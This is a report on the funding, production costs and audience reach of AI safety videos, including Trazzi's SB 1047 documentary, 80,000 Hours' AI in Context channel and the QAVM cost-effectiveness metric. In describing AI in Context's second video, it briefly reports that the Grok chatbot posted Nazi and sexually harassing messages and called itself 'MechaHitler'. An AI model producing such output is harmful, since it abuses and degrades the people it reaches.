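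Trazzi paid most of the money to other people. Editing cost the most, because he hired four editors between November and March. The next largest expenses were motion graphics, which two people worked on in February and March, and then music and sound, including an original score partly recorded with live instruments. The film cost about $5,200 per finished minute, nearly six times what he had planned but about a ninth of what Should We Studio's animated series *Ada* cost per minute.

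#### Where the time went

Trazzi hurried to finish a rough cut in November for The Curve, an AI conference that had offered him a screening. The team could reuse little of that work, because the editor he hired did not stay on the project and the team later dropped the software it had used. He spent much of December looking for a full-time editor. In January he could not afford to hire anyone else, and wildfires in Los Angeles disrupted the main editor's work.

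More money then arrived, and seven people worked on the film full time in February. Most of the music, graphics and sound had to wait until the edit was final in March. Trazzi spent April waiting for potential distributors. The *New York Times* and *Wired* showed strong interest, but the film did not fit their publication policies. He released it on YouTube on 5 May 2025, seven months after the veto.

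He said the film took so long partly because he raised more money than he had asked for and hired many professionals with it. He also said that a shortage of money held him up in December and January. Both explanations can be true because the money arrived in stages. He started with the budget for a small film and had to reorganise the work when he could afford a larger one.

A single grant covering the full cost would have avoided some of this. Trazzi thought having his team in place from the start would have saved about two months, and working in person would have saved another. Even with both savings, the film would have taken about 14 weeks, more than twice the six he originally planned. A regrantor with film production experience might have spotted that six weeks was too short for an hour-long documentary.

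#### What the film reached

When Trazzi wrote his account, the film had 20,000 views and 2,500 hours of watch time on YouTube. The average viewer watched about seven and a half minutes, a quarter of the film. It had another 100,000 views on X, but he gave no watch time for those. He and Marcus Abramovitch later disagreed over how to count viewing across all his work.

The film cost about $7.85 per view on YouTube, or $1.31 if views on X are included. It reaches his target of 100,000 views only if X is counted, and people there often see a video while scrolling past. An earlier short film of his had drawn about 40,000 views on a minimal budget, so the additional spending did not bring a larger YouTube audience.

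Trazzi thought his documentary about SB 1047 would have done better on a streaming service, because people do not expect to watch documentaries on YouTube. He also thought it should have begun by explaining what AI safety is and why anyone would regulate AI. The second explanation is more convincing. Many people watch long videos on YouTube, but someone who had never heard of the bill had little reason to click on a film about it, and even less after it was vetoed.

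The rough cut was screened at The Curve, he was in talks about showing the film in the UK Parliament, and he had started submitting it to festivals. In May 2025 he also hoped to send it to lawmakers in Britain and the United States, the people most likely to use it, but he had spent everything on production and would first need to raise more money. Because the film is about legislation, it could be worth its cost if a few legislators learned from it.

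His main lesson was to arrange distribution first. By then he was in touch with distributors willing to join a project from the beginning, and he expected their early involvement to secure both funding and an audience. He also wanted a fixed schedule, a realistic budget and more money for marketing. He had spoken to more than 50 film professionals and hired 16, so he would start his next film with people he knew.

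### Short videos, advice and the Frame Fellowship

Trazzi also received a grant of $2,000 a week to make short videos, slightly less than Miles's last LTFF grant, which came to about $2,340 a week for a year. The documentary cost as much as a year and a half of short videos at Trazzi's rate. Short videos are also less risky for a funder, because a creator can publish each one soon after making it and change course if nobody watches.

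CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, received $21,309 to advise established YouTubers, about a fifth of the likely cost of one Rational Animations video. The YouTubers already have audiences and pay for their own productions, so the money only has to cover CeSIA's expertise. But CeSIA has no control over whether they make a video or what they say in it. It would also be hard to tell how much its advice shaped a finished video, particularly if the YouTuber was already planning to cover AI. In 2024, SFF awarded CeSIA $48,000 for the organisation in general, without mentioning this work.

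The Frame Fellowship, a programme for people who make videos about AI, ran from January to March 2026. It accepted 11 of more than 150 applicants, or about 7%, well under half the LTFF's acceptance rate in 2023 and early 2024. Judging by the number of applicants, funders probably have many more video-makers to choose from now than when Miles started.

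## AI in Context: a channel paid for inside a grant-funded charity

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, runs AI in Context as one of its six programmes and pays for it from its own budget. The channel's team, who are employees of the charity, could therefore start filming without applying to an outside funder, whereas Michaël Trazzi had to keep raising money while he made his documentary.

In mid-2024, 80,000 Hours decided to start a video programme after its marketing team had some success with videos about global problems. Chana Messinger started as its head in February 2025, and Aric Floyd, a former actor, joined her as presenter. They launched AI in Context on 9 July 2025 with a 34-minute video about AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, rapid AI progress could lead to human extinction or, if things go better, an extreme concentration of power.

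### Where the budget comes from

Open Philanthropy lists thirteen grants to 80,000 Hours up to February 2025, worth $39.4 million in total. Nine, worth $28.8 million, were for general support, which the charity can spend as it sees fit. The other four, worth $10.6 million, were for marketing. None was for video, so anyone searching these records for AI in Context would miss it. Open Philanthropy classed all thirteen as capacity building, the same category it used for its grants to Rational Animations.

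Open Philanthropy was by far 80,000 Hours' largest donor. Its grants up to the end of 2024 equal about 68% of the $54 million in income that 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* (2025) lists for 2012 to 2024. That share is approximate because the charity may have recorded some grants in a later year. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) states that the foundation, 80,000 Hours' former parent charity, also depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding.

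80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts total donations at about £45 million by January 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than £20 million. The next-largest donor, an anonymous one, had given between £1 million and £2 million. Jaan Tallinn had given between £100,000 and £400,000, most recently in 2024.

In May 2024, 80,000 Hours reported that it had received £30.9 million in total. It received about £14 million more over the next twenty months, while it was planning and launching the channel. The two Open Philanthropy grants listed for that period make up about half of the £14 million. Much of the rest probably also came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, since it gave again in 2026 and no other donor has given more than £2 million in total.

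The most likely source of money for the first video is a $6.6 million general support grant from October 2024, a few months after 80,000 Hours decided to start the programme. The charity also took in $11.1 million more than it spent over 2023 and 2024, and it was not fundraising when it published its 2025 review, so it could hire a presenter and a film crew without first persuading a funder that people would watch the videos.

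The $2.7 million marketing grant of February 2025 is a less obvious source. According to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* (2025), it was for advertising and other marketing to expand the reach of the website, newsletter and career advice service. A few months later, the marketing team decided to cut its spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and put more effort into unpaid content, starting with video. That could have freed money for AI in Context, but 80,000 Hours did not say it moved any of the grant to the channel.

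The charity's 2025 budget of $10.43 million has no separate line for video. The first video cost about $126,000, or 1.2% of that budget. If Open Philanthropy's long-run share of the charity's income applied to this spending, Open Philanthropy paid for roughly $85,000 of the video.

Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has consisted of a company, 80,000 Hours Limited, which runs the programmes, and a charity, the 80,000 Hours Foundation, which handles donations and owns the intellectual property. *80,000 Hours Foundation*, a copy of the charity's entry in the public register, lists its purposes as careers advice for young people, education about charitable work and the relief of poverty. It does not mention AI or video.

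### What the first video cost

Floyd told Abramovitch that 80,000 Hours spent $50,750 directly on the AI 2027 video and about $75,200 on staff time. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, later put the total at about $160,000. The two estimates agree on direct spending and differ only in how they value staff time. Messinger counted about 450 hours of staff time, which works out to $167 an hour using Floyd's figure and $244 using hers.

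Both rates are well above ordinary pay at the charity. In 2024 it spent $4.69 million on the equivalent of 31 full-time staff, or about $151,000 each, roughly $85 an hour. So Floyd and Messinger probably included overheads such as rent and administration, or hours beyond the 450.

Neither total covers the cost of employing a video team all year. Two full-time employees would work more than 2,500 hours between April and December 2025, but Messinger counted only about 900 hours for the two long videos released that year. The team also made short clips and appeared on other channels, including Computerphile and Robert Miles's. A funder of a similar channel would also need to cover salaries between videos.

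### How the team made it

The AI 2027 video took about nine weeks to make. The team spent little time choosing the subject, three or four weeks on the outline and script, three days filming, and four and a half weeks editing.

The team chose a story because they thought people would watch one from an unfamiliar channel. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, they reasoned that a video on why AI might threaten humanity's existence would depend more on viewers already trusting the presenter. One reader had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than an argument whose assumptions viewers can examine.

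The reader has a point about what viewers should believe, but the team was probably right about what viewers would click on. Another reader later complained that the video did not make clear how much the scenario depends on its authors' guesses, or how many AI researchers doubt its assumptions. Even viewers who find the story engaging need that information to judge how likely it is.

The team rents a studio for filming and hires a director of photography, a lighting technician, a sound operator and assistants. Phoebe Brooks, who came from the film industry, managed, produced and edited the first video. Messinger credited her with its professional look, which was partly an accident because the team had been aiming for something closer to the news site Vox's explainer videos.

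Writing was the slowest step and the main reason the team did not release more videos. They were still changing both videos' scripts at the last minute, so they had to reshoot some parts and record extra narration. A single round of editing could involve more than 200 comments, on anything from the pace of a cut to whether to reshoot a whole section.

The team keeps working on a video after release, mostly on the title and the thumbnail, the small picture people see before they click. YouTube can show different thumbnails to different viewers and report which one does best. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video and runs each test for about six hours, with someone checking almost continuously for the first few days. The team probably made at least two of the three winning thumbnails after launch. It once tested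 thumbnails before release with paid advertisements, but the results did not match those on release.

### Results of the first two videos

The second long video was about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 Grok began posting Nazi and sexually harassing messages on X and calling itself "MechaHitler", as 80,000 Hours' *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* recounts. The table gives Messinger's figures for both videos in late December 2025, when the first had been out about three months longer than the second.

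| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Production time | About 9 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Direct spending | About $50,000 | About $64,000 |
| Total with staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Average share of video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

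Messinger assumed that the second video took as many staff hours as the first. Her totals actually give about $0.42 per hour for that video, but the difference is too small to matter.

The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. At $160,000, each view would then have cost between $3.20 and $10.67, about as much as a YouTube view of Trazzi's documentary. 80,000 Hours was therefore willing to pay for a video that it expected to be expensive for its audience size. The cost per hour was low because the video did better than anyone on the team had predicted.

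People spent more than twice as long watching this one video as they spent on all of the charity's content in 2024, including its website and podcast. Messinger's explanations for the success included the story, the cinematic style, a strong opening, an emotional ending, and Floyd's charm and knowledge of the subject. She considered repeated testing of titles and thumbnails crucial.

The charity also announced the video in a newsletter sent to about 500,000 people. It had built that list over years, partly with Open Philanthropy's marketing grants, so those grants helped AI in Context even if none of the money went into production. Most of the views did not come from the newsletter, though. The proportion of people who clicked on the video rose over time, which Messinger took to mean that the viewers who came through YouTube liked it more than the first viewers did, many of whom came from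 the newsletter.

### What an hour of watching is worth

Messinger thought that an hour of watching video could reasonably be worth anything from a third to one three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach, and they may be less attentive. But they are also less likely to have found the charity without the video.

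At the bottom of that range, the AI 2027 video cost the equivalent of $33 per hour of reading and the MechaHitler video $117. Messinger wrote that even these costs would be towards the lower end for programmes the charity considers worthwhile.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million and people spent 578,733 hours with its content, a cost of about $18 an hour. The first video is better value than that if an hour of watching is worth at least about 1/160 of an hour of reading, and the second if it is worth at least about 1/45. The comparison favors the videos, because the $10.38 million also paid for career advice, a job board and other services. The first video looks like good value across most of Messinger's range, but whether the second does depends more on who watched it.

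### Could the team do it again?

Messinger wrote that the second video showed the first was not "just a flash in the pan", though she also called the first "clearly very special". Both descriptions fit the figures. The second video got 54 times as many views as the team's highest forecast for the first, but less than a third of the first's actual views. On most days after the second came out, more people watched the first.

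The second video should have had an easier start, because the channel already had more than 150,000 subscribers. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, also recommended it and told his followers to watch it twice, but Messinger could see no clear effect on its views.

She thought people had shared the second video less. Only 1.1% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 4% for the first. She also thought that its story trailed off in the second half and that a new channel's second video was bound to seem less novel. People were more likely to click on the second video and watched a larger share of it, so the team does not seem to have made a worse video.

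Two videos are too few to show what a typical one will achieve, and the first is a poor basis for a forecast. A funder considering another video at a similar price would do better to plan around the second video's results, while allowing that the new one might perform closer to the team's original expectations.

The third long video, released around early 2026, was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In the post announcing it, the team said the first video had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million. They had decided they were "circling around the central message" and wanted to make a full argument for the danger at least once. One criticism of the AI 2027 video had been that it did not make an argument.

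Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours and also spoke to people with other views, including Bill Foster, a sitting member of Congress, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. The team said where they disagreed with the book. One reader thought the video might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on viewers. The team had avoided this kind of subject at launch because it required trust, so the video's reception is a better test of the channel than another dramatic scenario would be. However, 80,000 Hours has published cost and viewing figures for only the first two videos.

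The third video also took longer to make. Because of the holidays, the team decided not to publish it in the last quarter of 2025, and took on a more ambitious project. In a comment under her retrospective, Messinger wrote that averaging more than three months per video seemed bad to her, because transformative AI might arrive soon.

To speed up production, the team hired Brooks full time, added an operations associate, Sage Bergerson, and contracted another editor and animator. They planned for Brooks, Floyd and an outside writer to work on separate scripts at the same time. Including Messinger, the team had at least four staff. At the charity's average staff cost in 2024, four full-time staff would cost about $600,000 a year, excluding filming costs. If the team released four long videos a year, staff alone would cost about $150,000 per video, close to the full cost of the first one.

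### No final measure of impact

80,000 Hours wants the videos to cause career changes, raise the status of ideas about AI risk and motivate people to act. In its 2025 review, the charity said it had not yet decided which measures to prioritise. Messinger wrote in December that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed what people did. When a reader asked what the team was evaluating the videos for, she agreed that it had no final measure and didn't know how much impact it was having. She called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to have an answer within three to six months. The post about the third video includes no new measure.

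The charity does track results in other parts of its work, and knows of 142 people who found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024. It reduced its advertising in 2025 because an internal analysis suggested that the advertisements, which had reached hundreds of millions of people, were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. The same could be true of a popular video. Someone who watches for nine minutes learns more than someone who sees an advertisement, but may be no more likely to work on AI safety.

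Tracking viewers from the videos to the charity's website, and then to applications for advice or jobs, would show whether the videos brought in the people that the advertisements had failed to attract. It would miss people who acted months later without using the link.

Shortly after the first launch, an academic followed the link from the AI 2027 video to the charity's job board and found that three of the top five listings were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He feared that the charity was sending inexperienced people to companies that would use them to build more powerful AI. Another reader accused the charity of listing jobs that directly advance AI capabilities. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that its policy is not to list such jobs at the leading companies, and that it aims to list jobs that can contribute to safety. Critics who think that safety work inside these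 companies speeds up their progress could still count a career change caused by the video as harm.

With the third video, the team tried to make the next steps clearer by building a new page that directs viewers to more background, ways to gain skills or current opportunities, depending on what they need. One reader asked for suggestions for people who would not work in AI safety, such as where to donate or how to meet others with the same concerns.

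## What the money bought in viewing time

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published what Abramovitch believed was the first public estimate of how much viewing time AI safety channels get per dollar. Chen helps run Manifund, where AI safety videos had been among the most popular projects, and he wanted better evidence before putting more money into them. Abramovitch, a regrantor there, complained that people who fund AI safety rarely compare costs with results the way GiveWell does for global health charities. He started with YouTube because view counts are public.

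### How they counted

Abramovitch estimated viewing time for every channel as he had for Miles's, multiplying views by video length and by the share watched. If creators sent him their actual watch time, he used that instead. Otherwise he assumed a share of 33%, a figure he took from conversations with creators. He expressed the total in viewer-minutes, meaning one minute watched by one person.

Abramovitch counted people's time as a cost, even if nobody had paid for it, and asked unpaid creators what they could have earned elsewhere. He then subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors. This is reasonable for a channel that earns little but gives odd results for one that nearly supports itself. He put the cost of the podcast Cognitive Revolution at $750,000 over two years and its income at $500,000. Using the $250,000 difference instead of the full cost makes the podcast look three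 times as cost-effective. With an income of $700,000 it would look fifteen times as cost-effective, and if it broke even the formula would divide by zero. Abramovitch admitted that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

He didn't want to treat every minute as equally valuable, so he multiplied the total by three weights to get quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM):

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

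| Weight | What it measures | How he set the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qa, quality of audience | How much it matters that these people are watching | 1 is a person chosen at random from the whole world; most audiences fall between 1 and 10 |
| Qf, fidelity of message | How important the message is and how well the video gets it across | 1 is an average Robert Miles video; a video scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of Miles |
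| Qm, alignment of message | How closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear | 1 is the funder's preferred message and −1 is its exact opposite |

Suppose a 12-minute video costs $20,000 and gets 100,000 views. If viewers watch a third of it on average, that is 400,000 viewer-minutes, or 20 per dollar. With an audience weight of 4, a fidelity weight of 0.5 and an alignment weight of 0.8, each minute counts as 1.6, which gives 32 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar.

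Abramovitch invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own weights. One reader suggested using Anthropic's videos as the reference for fidelity, because Miles is at the top of the field. That would multiply every channel's fidelity weight by the same number, so the ranking would stay the same.

### The results

Abramovitch found that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours. The best results came from AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse.

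Michael Dickens, a reader, recalculated the results using views instead of minutes. He also published scores that combine each channel's views per dollar with its viewer-minutes per dollar, which can be used to estimate the minutes. The table gives both measures before any weights are applied. Most of the figures for minutes could be off by 5% or 10%, and those for Rational Animations and Doom Debates by more.

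| Channel | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | About 360 | 36 |
| AI Species | About 350 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | About 250 | 23 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | About 170 | 35 |
| AI Risk Network | About 140 | 8 |
| The Inside View (Michaël Trazzi) | About 60 | 7 |
| Robert Miles | 32 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | About 30 | 5 |
| Doom Debates | About 20 | 1 |
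| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 18 | 217 |

Trazzi's clips rank last by minutes watched but first by views. The other channels move by two places at most, so the choice of measure matters mainly to a funder deciding whether to pay for short clips.

For comparison, Abramovitch worked out what the same dollar would buy elsewhere:

- **Paying people to watch.** At the average world income of about $6 an hour, a dollar buys 10 viewer-minutes.
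- **Promoting an existing video on YouTube.** An advertiser pays about 3 cents for a view of 15 seconds, so a dollar buys about 8 viewer-minutes.
- **A Super Bowl advertisement.** In 2025, 30 seconds cost $8 million and reached 120 million people, which again comes to about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch tripled this to 24 because the audience is mostly American.

These prices exclude the cost of making the video. Comparing 150 to 300 QAVM with 8 viewer-minutes exaggerates the channels' advantage, because the weights have already raised the channels' scores. Abramovitch gave every channel an audience weight of at least 2, reasoning that people with internet access and free time are better off than the world average. Chen thought that using a random person as the baseline might inflate the totals, and said he and Abramovitch were more confident in the channels' ranking than in the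 value of one QAVM.

Comparing plain minutes avoids this problem. On that basis, AI in Context's first video got about 45 times as many viewing minutes per dollar as YouTube promotion, and Rational Animations got nearly four times as many. Even the weakest entries got about twice as many as promotion.

Mox, the San Francisco venue where Abramovitch had asked people about their favourite creators, pitched a three-month programme to train twenty new video-makers. Its proposal, *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, cited a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar in support. That is close to a simple average of the channels in the table. The average across all the money spent was probably lower, because Rational Animations spent more than all the other channels combined and got about 30 minutes per dollar. To reach 120, the new creators would also have to match people who had already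 built an audience.

### Robert Miles at several prices

Miles's entry in the table changes most when his own figures replace Abramovitch's.

| Viewing counted | Cost counted | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Own channel, as estimated: 31.6 million minutes | $1 million | 32 |
| Own channel, as Miles reported: 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 |
| Own channel, as Miles reported: 46.4 million | $302,575 in grants | 153 |
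| Own channel and later Computerphile videos: 121.2 million | $302,575 in grants | 401 |
| Own channel and all his AI videos on Computerphile: 143.7 million | $302,575 in grants | 475 |

Miles would rank seventh in the table at 32 minutes per dollar, fifth at 153, and first at 401 or more. Weighting widens these differences. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, so 32 minutes per dollar becomes about 380 QAVM per dollar, and 153 becomes more than 1,800.

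The $1 million figure is a guess that allows for Miles's unpaid work. The grant total is an imperfect measure of what the videos cost because it leaves out that work and his Patreon income but includes money for his other projects.

Counting Miles's Computerphile videos raises the score most, but it is also the hardest choice to defend, because other people filmed, edited and published them and the cost excludes their work. Leaving the videos out would also be unfair, because the grants let Miles spend time on them. A funder could count part of the viewing time, but nobody has suggested how much.

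The best starting point for a funder who wants to know what its own money bought is 153, which uses actual watch time and grants. Its main faults bias it in opposite directions. Someone comparing Miles with creators whose unpaid time Abramovitch counted should use 46 instead, or those creators will look worse simply because their costs include unpaid time.

Abramovitch said he would update the entry as soon as Miles replied, but his article still gives the original cost and viewing time. He also planned to extend the comparison to podcasts, books and articles, and later to research and policy work. No revised or expanded version seems to have appeared by October 2026.

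### Why Rational Animations came eighth

Trazzi was surprised that Rational Animations ranked only eighth despite having the most views. Abramovitch answered that the studio spends "a boatload of money", more than everyone else combined, and that it ranked eighth even without the weights.

Rational Animations got fewer viewer-minutes per dollar than AI in Context because people watched its videos less. Both channels' videos seem to have cost around $100,000 or somewhat more each. At about 30 viewer-minutes per dollar, a typical Rational Animations video brought in around 3 million viewer-minutes, compared with roughly 45 million for AI in Context's AI 2027 video by that September. A large budget does not lower the ratio by itself, because a studio that spends ten times as much can also make ten times as many videos.

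Abramovitch compared the average for Rational Animations' whole catalogue with AI in Context's first video, an exceptional hit. Chana Messinger warned in the same discussion that people should expect AI in Context's next video to do less well. By her later figures, the MechaHitler video had produced about 144 viewer-minutes per dollar by December 2025. That is less than half the first video's figure at the time of Abramovitch's comparison, but nearly five times Rational Animations' average.

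Another reader wrote that he would rather fund 80,000 Hours than Rational Animations if 80,000 Hours could make videos for about $100,000 each that were even a tenth as good as its first. The figures just about support this, since a tenth of 360 is 36.

Trazzi complained partly about the audience weights, which were 4 for Rational Animations and 12 for Miles. Raising the studio's weight to 12 would triple its score to at most about 180 QAVM per dollar, within Abramovitch's range for a good channel. But its rank by unadjusted minutes would stay the same, so to rate the studio highly, a funder has to believe that its viewers or its message are unusually valuable.

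### Work outside the comparison

Abramovitch left out Kurzgesagt, and Should We Studio's *Ada* has no channel of its own. The table below applies the same calculation to both, as well as to AI in Context's later figures and two films. The figures for Kurzgesagt and *Ada* are the least certain because they are based on how similar videos performed.

| Work | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
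|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 video, by December 2025 | 56 | 525 |
| MechaHitler video, by December 2025 | 16 | 144 |
| Kurzgesagt, typical long video | 20 to 100 | 70 to 330 |
| *Writing Doom* | 25 | 228 |
| *Ada*, if it matched earlier TED-Ed videos | 2 to 10 | 10 to 50 |
| Trazzi's SB 1047 documentary, YouTube only | 0.13 | About 1 |

The Kurzgesagt range assumes that people watch a third of a ten-minute video, and the range for *Ada* assumes about five minutes per view. Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence, won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute. A reader calculated the 228 minutes per dollar from the film's 507,000 views, assuming that people watched a third of it and that it cost $20,000 to make. Trazzi believed Shepherd had made it for less, although paying her for her time would have raised the cost.

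The documentary got about 1 viewer-minute per dollar, so paying people the average world wage to watch it would have been cheaper. Having a few lawmakers in the audience could justify the cost only if the audience weight were very large. Abramovitch's scale allows for this, and he suggested a weight as high as a billion for an audience consisting only of the US president. But a high weight requires evidence that such people watched.

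The Future of Life Institute awarded *Writing Doom* a contest prize after the film had been made. The 228 figure leaves out the losing entrants, who covered their own costs.

### The dispute with Trazzi

Trazzi found several problems with the data. The most serious was with his own TikTok clips. Abramovitch had received their view count but no watch time, and so estimated it by multiplying the views by a typical clip length and the share of a clip watched. Trazzi said the result was too low by a factor of ten, and later counted 4.15 million minutes of watch time between 15 June and 10 September 2025.

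The two also disagreed about cost. Trazzi had worked for four weeks on a grant of $2,000 a week and wanted to count $8,000. Abramovitch counted all thirteen weeks since the first clip, or $26,000, because otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. He had applied the same rule to other channels. Trazzi accepted the higher cost. Even so, his clips came out at 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18, which would move them from last place to fifth.

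By contrast, the estimate for the Future of Life Institute's podcast was too high. Abramovitch had divided about 17 million views for the institute's whole channel by an assumed cost of $500,000 for the podcast. Trazzi counted about 1 million views for the podcast and pointed out that around 12 million of the channel's views belonged to three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, which probably had large separate budgets. The correction lowers the podcast's figure from 34 views per dollar to 2. Abramovitch agreed that his figures for it had a wide margin of error.

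Trazzi also doubted that people watch a third of a podcast on average. Viewers watched an average of 12% of his own most popular podcasts, compared with about 40% of a good 12-minute video. Abramovitch's method could therefore overestimate viewing minutes nearly threefold for podcasts without real watch-time data.

Paid promotion can make this much worse. If a creator pays 3 cents each for views of an hour-long podcast and most viewers leave after 15 seconds, the real return is about 8 minutes per dollar. An estimate based on everyone watching a third of the hour would be 660, more than any channel in the table. Abramovitch replied that advertising is already included in a channel's costs and that it works poorly unless people like the video anyway. That is a good answer for channels that supplied their watch time, but it doesn't correct the figures he had to estimate.

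The weights were as contentious as the data. Abramovitch gave The Inside View an overall weight of 0.2, a sixtieth of Miles's 12. Trazzi objected that one of his most watched videos was an interview with Miles, and that Cognitive Revolution, which had about twelve times his weight, had republished one of his interviews. His objection to the fidelity weight is convincing, because an interview conveys its message no better on another channel. The audience weight could reasonably differ, because the same interview can reach a better audience there.

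Trazzi's own calculation gave The Inside View a weight of 2.7, which would raise its score from about 12 to 160 QAVM per dollar with no change in viewing time. He gave his YouTube videos the maximum score for alignment with his own values, as most creators would. He first rated his TikTok clips at 2, then halved that after another reader questioned whether anything on TikTok could keep nine-tenths of Miles's fidelity.

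He had offered to help with the data and suggested delaying publication, which Abramovitch refused. Chen said they were short of time and preferred to publish early and take corrections in public. Abramovitch had previously criticised Trazzi's Manifund project as wasteful spending, but denied that this had influenced the weights. A funder can avoid the argument by starting with unweighted minutes, checking which figures came from creators, and applying its own weights.

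### How much later minutes matter

Dickens questioned using minutes as a measure at all. He suspected the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, so the measure would overrate long videos. Another reader said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one.

Abramovitch replied that he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes, which implies that an hour is worth at least 17 to 20 times as much as two minutes. Dickens suggested using the logarithm of viewing time, which would make an hour worth only about six times as much. If every minute counted equally, an hour would be worth 30 times as much.

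Advertisers' prices give some independent evidence that a view is worth more when people watch for longer. Drew Spartz reported that long videos earn 10 to 100 times as much per view as short clips. People probably spend 10 or 20 times as long on a long video, so this is roughly the gap we would expect if value rose in proportion to time. The effect is weaker among long videos, where his earnings per view less than doubled when the length quadrupled. However, advertisers want to sell products, and a good audience for that may not be a good audience for a warning about AI.

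Defenders of short clips argued that the platform will show someone more videos on a subject after they watch one. Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) notes that a TikTok clip may be a person's first contact with AI safety, whereas YouTube viewers who like the subject tend to subscribe to every channel on it. His most popular clip had 1.4 million views. About 15% of viewers watched it to the end, and 11,000, or less than 1%, followed him afterwards.

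Trazzi's own experience supports the case for longer exposure. He heard a podcast about the AI 2027 scenario, read the scenario, and then watched videos about it by Spartz and AI in Context, and he felt he understood more each time. Abramovitch likewise thought people often need one to three years of contact with these ideas before they change careers.

The first minute probably does more than any later one to make someone aware of a problem, but a capacity-building funder is mainly paying for more than awareness, so Abramovitch's small discount for later minutes seems closer to the truth for that funder than a logarithm. A funder trying to inform the general public has more reason to side with Dickens. Neither funder can apply its preferred discount exactly, because YouTube does not tell creators how much each person has watched across several channels.

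### Growth, the next dollar and failed channels

Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, argued that the method is unfair to young channels. A new show has to spend money before it has an audience, so comparing its first year with another channel's first ten makes it look worse. Dickens agreed that most of Doom Debates' expected value came from the chance that it would become much bigger.

Abramovitch refused to include forecasts because every creator could argue that their channel was about to grow. He thought it fairer to measure what had already happened, make small grants and give more to whatever worked. This is sensible for a public ranking, but a funder still has to guess how a channel will do. Dickens suggested some ways to make that guess more rigorous, such as fitting a curve to past growth and trusting a long record more than a single hit.

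Even established videos keep gaining views after the money is spent. The AI 2027 video had roughly 4.5 million views when Abramovitch compared the channels and 8.9 million by late December. Rational Animations' channel had about 34 million views by mid-2026. Dividing those views by the grants it had received up to September 2025 gives about 8 views per dollar, up from 5. The true improvement is smaller, because some of the increase came from short clips and the studio has spent more money since.

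Abramovitch also acknowledged that he had measured average cost-effectiveness, when a funder needs to know the effect of an additional dollar, which can be very different. Cognitive Revolution scored well, but it already pays for itself, so a donation might add little to what its host would have made anyway. Miles had worked on a tiny budget for years, so more money might have let him hire an editor and finish more videos, or it might only have raised his pay without leading to more videos.

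One reader pointed out that anyone judging AI safety video as a whole must also count projects that collapsed or never found an audience, and nobody in the discussion had an answer to this problem. If a funder gives equal grants to ten new creators, and one produces 300 viewer-minutes per dollar while the other nine produce 5 each, the average is 34.5. A later comparison based on the channels people remember would probably include only the successful one. The 150 to 300 QAVM that Abramovitch reported describes successful channels, and a funder of beginners should expect much less.

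Abramovitch also excluded Dwarkesh Patel, whose very successful podcast has many powerful listeners. Chen wanted to include him, but Abramovitch thought too few episodes were about AI safety. None of the people Abramovitch questioned had named Patel. A reader replied that the weights were meant to deal with this sort of channel.

### Emails and changed minds

One commenter compared QAVM to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch said he ultimately wanted people to think, change careers, protest or write to their governments, so Trazzi looked for a video that had made people act.

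On 30 May 2025, a small channel, Siliconversations, released a video on how to email a political representative about AI in 17 seconds, using a tool made by ControlAI. According to Trazzi, the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one per 40 views. Rational Animations' video with ControlAI got 1.4 million views, but he understood from people at both organisations that it led to far fewer emails.

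If the second video produced fewer than 2,000 emails, that is fewer than one for every 700 views. At about $100,000 for the animation, each email would have cost more than $50. Trazzi thought Siliconversations did better because its whole video was about sending the email, whereas Rational Animations left its request to the end.

The gap is large enough that small errors in the numbers would not matter. But the two videos had different audiences, and neither organisation ran the comparison as an experiment. Sending an email that takes 17 seconds is also one of the easiest things a viewer can do, so it doesn't follow that Siliconversations would have been better at persuading people to spend years on AI safety research.

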